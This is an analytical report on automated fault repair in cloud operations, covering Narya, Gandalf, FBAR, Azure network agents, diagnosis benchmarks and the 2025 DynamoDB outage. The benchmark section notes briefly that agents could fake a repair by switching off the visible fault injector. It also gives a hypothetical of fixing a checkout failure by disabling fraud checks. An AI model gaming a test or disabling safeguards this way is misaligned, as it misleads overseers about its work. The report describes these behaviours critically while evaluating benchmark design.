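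Moving a running virtual machine usually causes only a brief pause, because Narya copies its memory while the machine keeps running. Some machines cannot be moved this way. Under the first plan, any still on the host after seven days are forcibly moved, which interrupts them. Microsoft's earlier strategy applied this plan to every flagged host, even if the host had stayed healthy all week.

None of the plans requires a diagnosis, because finding a root cause can take hours or days and customers' machines may be down in the meantime. *Deoxys* (2024) gives this reason when addressing the related problem of choosing an action for a host that is already unhealthy.

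### How it tests and selects a plan

Levy and colleagues found it extremely hard to predict which plan would work best, so Narya runs randomised trials on the live cloud. Each trial covers one kind of predicted failure. Narya assigns flagged hosts to plans, counts the interruptions that follow, and adopts the winning plan once a statistical test finds a clear difference.

To keep the comparison fair, a host that Narya flags twice gets the same plan both times, because a lasting fault such as a bad disk would otherwise affect the results of both plans. The count of interruptions also starts when Narya chooses the plan, so that it includes failures that occur before a slow plan takes effect. Each count lasts from 10 to 30 days and includes interruptions on the hosts that received the moved machines.

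These trials took a median of 29.5 days to reach a conclusion, and the longest took 140. Two never found a difference. Until a trial ends, Narya keeps applying the worse plan to many hosts.

A second method, called a multi-armed bandit, shifts hosts towards the better plan as results arrive. Suppose *n* hosts have followed a plan and suffered *c* interruptions in total. Narya represents its uncertainty about the plan's interruption rate by the distribution

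Gamma(1 + *c*, 1 + *n*),

which has a mean of (1 + *c*)/(1 + *n*) and becomes narrower as *n* grows. For each new host, it draws one random rate from every plan's distribution and chooses the plan with the lowest draw.

For example, plan X might have caused 9 interruptions on 99 hosts, and plan Y one interruption on 4 hosts. Their mean rates are 0.1 and 0.4, but four hosts are weak evidence, so Y's draw will still be lower than X's about 9% of the time, and Narya will occasionally try Y. If Y was just unlucky, its record will improve and Narya will use it more. The actual formula gives less weight to older results, and almost none after three months, because updates to the cloud can change which plan is best.

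Engineers also limit the bandit's choices. It needs a minimum number of observations before it can depart from the default probabilities, and engineers can reserve 5% or 10% of choices for continued exploration. They cap the number of hosts in a cluster that can refuse new virtual machines at once, so a faulty prediction rule cannot use up the spare capacity. When Levy and colleagues simulated one trial without these safeguards, the bandit settled on a single plan in 27% of runs, sometimes the worst one.

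### What the 26% measures

Narya's measure of success is the annual interruption rate,

AIR = (interruptions / total days of virtual-machine operation) × 365 × 100,

or the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year. If 100,000 virtual machines ran for 30 days with 500 interruptions, the rate would be about 6. Microsoft chose this measure over total downtime because long outages had become rare on Azure, and because even a short interruption can ruin a game or force a database through a long recovery.

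Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced the rate by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old strategy. Always choosing the best of the tested plans would have reduced it by 35.4%. In other months of 2020, the reductions were mostly between 20% and 40%. Narya had been in production for fifteen months, which Zhao and colleagues mistakenly give as the length of the comparison.

The figure covers only interruptions from the hardware-related host failures that Narya targets. Levy and colleagues estimated it by comparing the results of each tested plan with those of the original plan and projecting the difference across the whole fleet. Microsoft keeps the underlying rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many interruptions Narya prevented.

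Such an estimate can depend heavily on what it assumes would have happened otherwise. In July 2020, a firmware update caused one rule to flag many healthy hosts. The old strategy would have treated them all as failing, so Narya's estimated savings jumped. But engineers would probably have noticed the problem and changed the old strategy, so Levy and colleagues also published a corrected figure that assumes they did.

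Individual trials are stronger evidence than the overall percentage. One compared the first two plans for a fault that sometimes clears up by itself. Returning the host to service worked better, and the result was significant within about two weeks. The saving was 25.2% during the trial and 50.3% after Microsoft adopted the new plan everywhere, as expected if about half of the hosts had received the better plan during the trial.

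In other trials, remedies worked less well than the engineers expected. One was to move virtual machines away from hosts that reported a certain disk-controller error, because 85% of such hosts in past data had failed within a week. The trial showed no clear benefit at first, because many hosts failed too quickly or their disks were already too damaged for the move to work. After several months a benefit of about 28% emerged, mostly because the hosts had stopped accepting new virtual machines. The engineers then tried the soft reboot, which had done well in offline tests, but it failed on all 51 hosts where Narya attempted it because they did not meet the preconditions. If the company had deployed these remedies without a trial, it could easily have missed both results, because the remedies were plausible and some hosts would have recovered anyway.

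The old strategy was already a fixed rule that acted on predictions, so Narya's 26.2% benefit came from choosing better actions, not from predicting failures or removing human approval. The result therefore does not show whether a system should act alone or ask first. People also still analysed Narya's trials and monitored support tickets for harm that the interruption count missed.

*Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes Microsoft's successor to Narya, AFPD, which has been in operation since 2024 and combines prediction and mitigation with repair. Microsoft credits AFPD with a further reduction of over 36% in the total number of reboots, but this is the company's own statement, not a controlled comparison. The percentage also cannot be added to Narya's or ranked against it, because AFPD's figure covers all reboots and Narya's covers only interruptions from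 certain hardware faults.

### Gandalf: stopping a faulty rollout

Software updates also cause failures, and Azure installs hundreds of them a day. Microsoft rolls out each one gradually, first to test and canary machines and then region by region. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that monitors these rollouts and stops the ones that appear to be causing harm.

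The difficulty is working out which rollout to blame, or whether to blame any. About 45% of Azure's clusters receive more than one update on the same day, and faults also occur for unrelated reasons. In one case, servers in more than 200 clusters reported faults around the time of an operating-system update, but defective firmware was responsible. Gandalf makes its decision in four steps:

1. It looks for unusual levels of faults, such as crashes, reboots and failed requests.
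2. It measures how closely each kind of fault matches each current rollout in time and place.
3. It combines several rankings to find the rollout most likely to be responsible.
4. A statistical classifier decides whether the harm is serious enough to stop that rollout.

If the answer is yes, Gandalf sends a "no-go" signal, the deployment system stops the rollout, and the responsible team receives a ticket with the evidence. One version of the analysis covers the hour before and after an update reaches each machine, when most catastrophic problems appear. A slower version covers 30 days and can find problems such as one that surfaced more than 32 hours after an update and affected only a few machines at a time.

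Li and colleagues report that over eight months of updates to the software on customers' hosts, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 92.4%, which implies about 13 false alarms if each failure corresponds to one correct alarm. Its recall, the share of bad rollouts it caught, was 100%. This means that no bad rollout caused a high-severity outage, but Gandalf may have let through updates that did only minor damage, since those would not count as misses.

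Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8% on updates to the services that manage the cloud, with two false alarms and two missed problems in over 1,200 regional deployments. These figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions. Two false alarms at 94.9% precision imply about 37 correct alarms, and 37 correct alarms with two misses would give a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% looks more like the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, which would be a much easier standard to meet.

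Gandalf's accurate decisions do not prove that it improved outcomes. The evaluation had no comparison group of rollouts without Gandalf, so nobody knows how many of the 155 failures the engineers or simpler monitors would have stopped in time. These results would belong at E3 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, but they are strong evidence for that level because Li and colleagues checked whether the system's decisions were right, and release managers who had been sceptical of those decisions came to enforce them.

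Gandalf is also a good candidate for autonomy because wrongly stopping a rollout usually causes a delay and some wasted investigation, while wrongly letting one continue could cause an outage across a region. The exception is an urgent security update. Microsoft had to install one on millions of hosts in early 2018, and a false alarm could have left customers exposed for longer.

### FBAR: a long record without a comparison

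Facebook has used a simpler closed loop for much longer. The company says it introduced Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR) in 2011 to deal with failures on individual servers. A program on each server checks for hardware and connection faults and raises an alert when it finds one. FBAR picks up the alert and runs a repair that engineers have written for that fault (Facebook, 2020). If the hardware needs replacing, FBAR takes the server out of service and asks data-centre staff to replace it. @Scale (2021), a site for engineers of large systems, describes FBAR as still in use a decade later and as receiving some of its alerts from machine-learning detectors. Even when machine learning detects the fault, the repair can be an ordinary script.

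In an earlier account, Facebook reported that two full-time engineers developed and maintained FBAR, which managed more than half of the company's infrastructure and did the work of about 200 system administrators. The last figure measures labour saved, and it depends on how Facebook estimated the time a person would have taken. Facebook also reported "dramatic increases in reliability" for services that came under FBAR's control. This compares the services before and after the change, so some of the gain may have come from other improvements that teams made while preparing their services for FBAR.

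An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, contains some indirect evidence of automatic repair at Facebook. During one six-month period, the company had only two weeks without an incident: Christmas week and the week when employees had to write reviews of their colleagues. This pattern is mainly evidence that people's changes cause incidents. The article interprets it as a sign that the infrastructure largely repairs itself when machines fail, since hardware presumably breaks at Christmas too. That is plausible, because many unrepaired hardware failures would be hard to reconcile with two weeks free of incidents. But two weeks are too few to separate the effect of automatic repair from that of spare servers, which would keep the site running for a while even if nothing were repaired.

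### Two reports from Azure's network

Narya, Gandalf and FBAR predate the current generation of agents. In two single-author papers from 2026, Arun Malik, who works on Azure's network at Microsoft, claims much larger gains from agents that repair network faults.

The first, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026), mainly describes an architecture. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and triggers a rollback if necessary. The system checks each plan against fixed rules before execution and blocks any action that could affect too many devices or services.

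Malik says that this design is in production and resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help. The paper also reports that repairs take minutes, compared with hours when people did them, an improvement of two orders of magnitude. The system takes an unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and none of these actions affected customers. The paper therefore reports outcomes as well as a design, but it gives percentages without the number of incidents and describes the human baseline only loosely. Without counts, readers can't tell how strong the safety result is, because zero harmful cases in 50 unnecessary actions would give an upper bound on the failure rate about 1,000 times higher than zero in 50,000.

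The August paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), gives more specific results from about 18 months on a network with over 12 million devices and roughly 3,000 incidents a day. At the start, common kinds of incident took an average of 10.2 hours to resolve. By the end, the incidents that agents resolved alone took five minutes, 122 times faster. Agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human help, and the number of categories they handled rose from 12 to 47 in six months. No autonomous action caused an incident in the two highest severity levels.

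The main problem is that the two repair times cover different sets of incidents. Suppose that 80 of every 100 incidents are easy and take people an hour each, while the other 20 are hard and take 47 hours each, for an average of 10.2 hours. If agents then resolve all the easy ones in five minutes each, comparing that time with the 10.2-hour average gives a 122-fold improvement. The real improvement on those incidents is 12-fold, and the average for all 100 falls by only 7%, to about 9.5 hours.

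The gap may be smaller, since Malik's baseline covers only common categories and the agents handle many of these. It may also be larger, because an incident that waits overnight for an engineer adds hours to the human average even if the repair itself is quick. The 96.6% covers only incidents that qualify, so calculating the rate for the whole network also requires the share that do. If that share were 40%, agents would be resolving about 39% of all incidents.

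The team made other changes during those 18 months. It standardised its rules in the first three months and later spent another three restructuring its monitoring data. Either change could have sped up repairs without the agents. A stronger comparison would randomly send some of the incidents that qualify for autonomous repair to engineers. Until Microsoft publishes something like that, both papers are closer to E3 than E4, although the second has a measured baseline. The fall from hours to minutes is still large enough that the agents very likely caused some of it.

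### What do the successful cases share?

The older systems each handle one kind of object, such as a host or a software rollout, and choose from a few actions that engineers prepared in advance. When Narya empties a host, other hosts can take over, and when FBAR removes a server, the rest of the site keeps running. A wrong action usually wastes some capacity or time instead of destroying anything. The systems act often enough for their operators to learn from the results. CorrOpt's controller for faulty network links has the same form, though the evidence for it comes from simulations.

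This last condition makes E4 evidence hard to reproduce. A randomised trial, like a record of clean runs, can take years for a company with few machines. A smaller operator can rely on a large provider's conclusion, but its hardware and workloads may differ enough to change which action is best. Even on Azure, the best response to one fault changed within three months.

Selective publication could explain part of this pattern. All the production figures for these systems come from the companies that built them. Companies have little reason to write about loops they switched off, and conferences have little reason to accept papers about loops that made no difference. Nobody knows how many narrow controllers failed without being reported, so the published cases are not enough to estimate a new controller's chance of success.

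Selection is a weaker explanation for Narya's result. Levy and colleagues report the soft reboot that never worked, the trials that found no difference, and the months when savings fell. They also assigned plans at random, so the individual comparisons do not depend on engineers picking favourable hosts. Selection may have affected which system Microsoft published, but it is unlikely to have produced a 50% reduction in interruptions within a randomised trial.

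Selection bias is a bigger problem for the conclusion that loops succeed because they are narrow. Virtual machine interruptions are easy to count, and hosts are easy to assign at random. An agent that repairs unfamiliar outages has neither advantage, so its performance would be hard to measure even if it worked well. Published results would therefore favour narrow systems whether or not narrowness helps loops succeed. They are good evidence that some narrow loops work, but very weak evidence about whether broad ones do.

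## How well do current AI agents diagnose and repair faults?

The closed-loop systems that have worked well in production choose from a few prepared actions. Agents are meant to handle faults that nobody prepared for. Most of the evidence about them comes from benchmarks, in which researchers deliberately break a test system or replay the records of a past failure. Such tests rank low on the evidence scale of Zhao and colleagues, but they can separately measure three abilities that a real incident requires together: finding the cause, choosing a repair, and carrying it out without doing new damage.

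In the payment incident, an agent diagnoses the fault if it traces the slow checkout to the release that leaks memory. It chooses the right repair if it picks a rollback over a restart. To carry out the repair, it has to roll back the right service to a version that still works with the current database, without changing anything else. An advisory system needs only the first two abilities, and engineers can still use it if it is sometimes wrong, but a system that acts alone needs all three in the same incident.

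### How a live benchmark works

AIOpsLab, one of the two benchmarks on which Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, lets agents operate a running application that contains a fault. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a larger successor with 90 problems, 34 of which come from AIOpsLab and ITBench. The name refers to site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running. Each problem goes through five steps:

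1. The benchmark starts an application, such as a small social network, on Kubernetes and sends it simulated user traffic.
2. It injects a fault. In one problem, it gives the service that handles users the wrong network port, so requests to that service fail.
3. It provides tools for reading measurements, logs and records of individual requests, and for running commands that inspect or change the system.
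4. The agent submits a written diagnosis, tries to repair the fault, and reports when it has finished.
5. The benchmark scores the diagnosis and the repair separately.

A language model scores the diagnosis against the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the component where the fault began, described the fault in detail, and judged its extent correctly. A diagnosis needs at least 7/9 to pass, so it cannot pass if it fails one of these areas completely. An expert independently graded 100 diagnoses and agreed with the model on 95. An ordinary program scores the repair by checking that the fault has gone and the service has recovered, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

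In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the program that injects the fault runs where the agent can see it, so an agent can appear to repair the system by finding that program and switching it off. Some benchmarks also inject only symptoms, such as dropped packets, which an agent can fix only by stopping the tool that causes them. Clark and colleagues designed SREGym to avoid these problems by hiding the injector and creating defects that an agent can actually correct.

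### How often do agents repair the fault?

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem. They then repeated the test with unrelated disturbances, such as a component that crashes and recovers by itself. The table's last column gives the results with those disturbances.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run | Both, with disturbances |
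|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Diagnosis and repair are partly separate skills. Claude Code repaired 84% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 54% of those it had misdiagnosed. With Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 62% of the faults it had misdiagnosed, and about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

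Agents sometimes repaired a fault after misdiagnosing it. In some cases they applied a common remedy for a familiar symptom without identifying the cause. In others they detected that the failure persisted, revised the diagnosis and tried another repair. STRATUS made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts only take time in a test system, but in production each one changes a service that customers are using.

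SREGym's published scores cover success, time and the amount of text the model processes, but not interruptions to users during a repair. A repair that interrupts users can therefore score the same as one that doesn't, provided the service is healthy at the end. This means the benchmark tests the first two abilities better than the third.

Agents did much worse on 13 new problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lacked. Without disturbances, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28% of the new ones. The rate fell from 64% to 18% for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, and from 58% to 15% for Codex. In one new problem, a server's disk occasionally failed to return data. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

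Another group of new problems involves retries like those in the payment incident. A brief shock makes requests time out, and the resulting retries keep the service overloaded after the shock has passed. Agents reliably found the aggressive retry settings, but no agent identified both those settings and the shortage of capacity that made them dangerous. An engineer who followed such a diagnosis would correct the settings but leave the shortage in place.

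Thirteen problems are a small sample, though. Claude Code's score on them rose from 28% to 49% when Clark and colleagues added the disturbances, which should have made the problems harder. Chance probably explains much of that rise, so the size of the gap between old and new problems is uncertain too. Several of SREGym's developers also built STRATUS, but it did not get the best overall score.

### Finding the cause

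Some larger tests cover only diagnosis. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (short for "open root cause analysis") contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 gigabytes of measurements, logs and request records. An agent is told the half hour in which a failure occurred and has to name some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the starting time to within a minute. When Microsoft released the benchmark in January 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the failures.

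Scores have since roughly tripled. LLM Stats' public *OpenRCA* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites slightly higher results for RCAFlow, a system that receives written rules for handling faults.

ITBench-AA gives agents saved snapshots of 59 incidents from IBM's ITBench, so they can investigate faults but not repair them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *ITBench-AA* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May, at 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the company's updated leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%.

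A third benchmark, *ORCA-Bench* by Gong, Choi and colleagues, has a confusingly similar name to the first. It tested five leading models on an online shop made of 19 services. The agents could read the source code as well as the measurements and logs. Some tasks contained no fault, to test whether an agent would invent one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Requirement for full credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
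| OpenRCA | 335 failures | Every requested detail is right | 34% to 47%, depending on the system |
| ITBench-AA | 59 incidents, three runs each | All root causes and nothing else | 56.2% |
| ORCA-Bench | 1,079 tasks | Every root cause | 25.3% at medium difficulty |

These scores are not comparable, because the benchmarks score the same answer differently. Suppose one service caused an incident, and the agent names that service and two others. ITBench-AA gives credit for the share of named components that are real causes, so this answer scores 33%. On OpenRCA it scores zero, because the agent must name the right number of causes. ITBench-AA also gives zero if the agent misses any cause, even if it finds the rest. Penalizing extra names suits a closed loop better than an adviser, because an engineer can work with a list of three possible causes, but a system that restarts all three services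 makes two unnecessary restarts.

How well an agent diagnoses a fault depends partly on the information it starts with. On ORCA-Bench's hardest tasks, which began with a report such as "users are reporting site issues", the best model found the cause 10% of the time. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of its investigations. Gong and colleagues expect lower performance in real use, because company systems are larger and rely on undocumented knowledge. Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, sells a product for this work, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate. Agents might also do better with a company's runbooks and incident history, which the benchmark did not provide.

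An overall score can be a poor guide to how a method will perform on a particular system. RCAFlow solved 47% of the failures in one of OpenRCA's three systems and 34% in another. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines 11 systems from OpenRCA and two other families of benchmarks because engineers often treat the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system, where another method may work better.

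The benchmarks also concentrate on software services. SREGym, ITBench-AA and ORCA-Bench include network faults such as blocked connections or lost packets, but only within cloud applications. Their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would trace a bad route through a telecom operator's routers.

### What makes the scores better?

One remedy is to give the agent a written procedure. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a library for the procedure that best matches the symptoms and writes a new one if none fits. The system turns the procedure into code and runs all of it, so the agent cannot skip a step. It then compares the result with past incidents to decide what to investigate next.

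The Flow-of-Action paper tested agents on 90 faults of nine kinds injected into an online shop. With GPT-4-Turbo, its own agent scored 71% for locating the fault and 57% for naming its type, against 48% and 23% for a simpler agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools. The averages were 64.01% and 35.50%. The scoring was lenient, because an agent could name up to three causes and lost only a tenth of a point for each wrong one. An answer that named one real cause and two services that were not at fault would score 80%.

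Giving an agent a library of procedures helped more than giving it a better model. Flow-of-Action, which has such a library, scored 54% with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the simpler agent scored 36% with GPT-4-Turbo. When Pei and colleagues removed the library, Flow-of-Action's score with GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 15%.

But a procedure both puts the work in order and provides knowledge about particular faults, such as which measurement distinguishes a slow disk from a slow network. Gopal and Krishnan separated these two kinds of help on OpenRCA, using GPT-5.2. They extracted the unusual measurements in advance and gave every version of their agent the same evidence.

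Their procedure was general: list the unusual readings, group them, analyse each group, choose a cause, and review the choice. The knowledge was a set of rules that a model had written after studying failures and their correct causes in one copy of a system. Gopal and Krishnan then tested the agent on 78 failures in a second copy, with these results:

| | With the general procedure | Without it |
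|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 11 solved (14%) | 22 solved (28%) |
| With the rules | 28 solved (36%) | 33 solved (42%) |

Adding the rules to the procedure increased the number of solved failures from 11 to 28, and the difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many combinations. Removing the procedure also seemed to help, but that difference was not significant after the correction. Part of the problem was an instruction to prefer the earliest unusual reading, which may be unrelated to the fault.

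The two studies are compatible if procedures help mainly by supplying fault-specific knowledge. Flow-of-Action's procedures contained such knowledge, while Gopal and Krishnan's five steps did not. RCAFlow's results also suggest that this knowledge matters, since its scores drop from 34–47% to 10–16% without its knowledge base. The two studies may also differ because newer models need less help organising an investigation than GPT-3.5 did.

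This makes it valuable for an operations team to keep a record of past incidents that includes the confirmed cause of each and the evidence that revealed it. However, the rules in this experiment were transferred between two copies of the same system. They may be much less useful in a system with a different design, or for a fault that has never occurred before.

Better evidence also improves diagnosis. Gopal and Krishnan tested a simple method that ranks components by how extreme their readings are. The right component was in the top three 64% of the time when they specified which group of measurements to use, but only 14% of the time, close to chance, when they didn't. On ORCA-Bench, removing access to the source code reduced every model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

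Agents often stop investigating too soon. In SREGym, they treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and in some runs they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it did not fit that diagnosis. Gopal and Krishnan saw OpenRCA's own agent make the same mistake, often without examining all the files. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) addresses this by also scoring whether an agent collected the evidence it needed, which can reveal that a correct answer was partly a guess.

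Longer investigations do not necessarily produce better diagnoses. On ITBench-AA in May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Agents that kept searching tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

### Are agents accurate enough to advise?

An agent's advice can be useful even when the agent isn't accurate enough to act unattended. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to diagnose an incident and ten minutes to check an agent's suggestion. If the suggestion is right half of the time, the average falls to 40 minutes, because every incident needs the ten-minute check but only half still need the hour of diagnosis. The agent saves time as long as it is right more than one time in six. On these invented figures, an agent that matched the best ORCA-Bench result at medium difficulty would save about five minutes per incident,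 while one that matched the 10% result on vague reports would add four.

This assumes that the engineer recognises a wrong suggestion. If the engineer believes half of the wrong ones and loses an extra hour each time, the agent that is right half of the time saves five minutes on average instead of 20. An agent that reports when it can't identify the cause could therefore be more useful than one that always names a cause and scores slightly higher.

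Field evidence that advice improves repairs is scarce. CorrOpt's advice to technicians is one of the few measured cases, but the advice came from fixed rules and the measurement had no control group. None of the 14 copilots and six read-only investigators in the audit by Zhao and colleagues had a controlled comparison of outcomes. Jonathan Lebert of Booz Allen told TechTarget that organisations currently benefit most from using AI to support decisions, but gave no figures. A company could test whether advice helps by withholding the agent's suggestions from randomly chosen incidents and comparing recovery times.

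### Why is a good average not enough for unattended repair?

The earlier example of a 20-step plan assumed that each step was right 99% of the time. At 95%, still assuming independent errors, the chance of getting all 20 steps right falls to

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To complete all 20 steps correctly 95% of the time, an agent would need to be right 99.7% of the time at each one.

Twenty steps is a realistic length, since SREGym's agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a repair. But the calculation applies only to errors that nobody corrects, and a bad query usually wastes little time because the agent can run another. Suppose a check catches four out of five errors, and the agent can undo the step and try again as often as necessary. The chance of getting all 20 steps right then rises from 36% to about 81%. Checks and undo can thus make a mediocre agent much more reliable,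 but about one run in five would still contain an unnoticed error.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 61% of its SREGym runs. At one extreme, it might always succeed on 61% of the problems and always fail on the rest. At the other, it might have a 61% chance on every problem, and would then succeed three times in a row on only about 23% of them. A team could let the agent act alone on problems it always solves, but in the second case there would be none. The share of problems an agent solves in every run is therefore a better guide than its average score to whether it can act alone.

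Benchmarks should score harmful side effects separately. Bilal and colleagues propose evaluating the whole job, including whether the agent followed policy, recovered from its own mistakes and needed human help. Artificial Analysis already runs a test in simulated office software that counts only the objectives an agent completes without violating a guardrail. Under the same rule, a repair benchmark would give no credit to an agent that fixed a checkout failure by turning off fraud checks.

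### What does the Microsoft document study add?

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, reports that three leading models lost or corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 edits. In the main experiment the models worked without tools, so they were not agents in the usual sense. TechTarget's 25% corruption figure comes from this paper, but TechTarget reported a different claim.

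The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, using pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each edit. After ten pairs of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%.

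About 80% of the damage came from sudden losses of at least ten percentage points over a pair of edits. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such loss. Short tests were also misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but 48% and 64%, respectively, after 20.

Laban and colleagues found that giving four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code made their results worse by an average of six percentage points. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, lost only about three points. The study used only a basic set of tools and chose tasks that a short program could not solve, so it does not prove some commentators' claim that tools make agents less capable.

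The closest equivalent in operations is a configuration file that an agent edits repeatedly over several months. If one edit deletes a firewall rule, later edits will start from the damaged file. Formal syntax may only partly protect against such damage. The study included other kinds of code and configuration, but Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved nearly everything.

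Most repairs are less exposed to this problem. An agent that changes one setting with a command does not have to reproduce the rest of the file. The models in the study also got no feedback on whether an earlier edit had gone wrong, whereas an operations team can compare each version with the last, verify it and restore the old one. The 25% figure therefore can't be used as an error rate for network or server repairs. The pattern of rare, large and silent errors is more likely to apply to these repairs, and a team that tests an agent on only a few short tasks could easily miss it.

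## How do closed loops fail?

A wrong repair in a benchmark damages only a test system. In production, the harm also depends on what the surrounding systems allow the repair to do. The best public evidence comes from outage reports. Most of these concern older automation, because few language-model agents have write authority yet. But an agent with the same authority could fail in the same ways, since most of these failures depend little on how a system reaches its decisions.

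Outage reports are limited evidence. Companies write them about their own failures, usually only the large ones, and seldom count how often the same automation worked. A missing safeguard is also easier to identify after an outage than before it.

### Two automatic processes interfere

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the service's main name in that region no longer had any addresses listed.

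A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so AWS uses software to update them. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. It regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers that each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

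Two of these Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence is the one AWS describes:

1. Enactor A picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began applying it to one name after another.
2. Enactor A met unusually long delays and had to retry several names. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing newer plans.
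3. Enactor B picked up plan 120 and quickly applied it to every name.
4. Enactor B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same moment, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced plan 120 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was so old, and the main name lost all its addresses.

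This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The Enactors ran the same code towards the same goal, which shows that loops can interfere with each other even when their aims do not conflict. Enactor A's check was out of date by the time it acted. Belter and Głąbowski raise the same problem about approved network changes.

The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any later plan. AWS does not explain which step failed. Having three Enactors protected the service against the loss of one, but all three depended on the same damaged records. Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes and had manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

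The recovery then overloaded another system. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to renew a lease on each of its physical servers every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management software tried to re-establish so many at once that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers cleared the queues by reducing the incoming work and restarting parts of the software, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. Other effects lasted until the afternoon.

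Human approval would probably not have prevented the original failure. People could not review such frequent changes to so many records, and an engineer would have been right to approve plan 100 when it was new. Limiting the Enactors' speed could have made the failure more likely, because slowness made the check go out of date.

The Enactors' task was already narrow, but their action envelope lacked two conditions. An Enactor should have compared the plans' ages each time it changed a name, and the clean-up should have skipped any plan in use. Either condition would probably have kept the name pointing to some addresses, although the second alone would have left it with old ones. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on.

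### Acting on old measurements

A single loop can also interfere with itself if it acts again before its measurements reflect its last action. Suppose traffic to the payment service suddenly rises to 1,000 requests a second. Each copy can handle 100, so the service needs ten copies, but it has six. Every minute, an autoscaler compares the number of copies in its readings, which are two minutes old, with ten and adds or removes the difference.

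If *N*ₜ is the number of copies after the adjustment at minute *t*, then

*N*ₜ = *N*ₜ₋₁ + (10 − *N*ₜ₋₂).

| Minute | Copies the autoscaler sees | Change | Copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | +4 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | +4 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | none | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | −4 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | −4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | none | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | +4 | 10 |

The service has enough copies after the first adjustment, but a minute later the autoscaler's count still shows six, so it adds four more. Later it removes too many for the same reason. The cycle repeats every six minutes while traffic stays the same. For two minutes of each cycle, the service has only six copies and cannot handle 400 of the 1,000 requests arriving each second. The average is exactly ten copies, which is enough for this traffic, so a team that looked only at averages would miss the problem.

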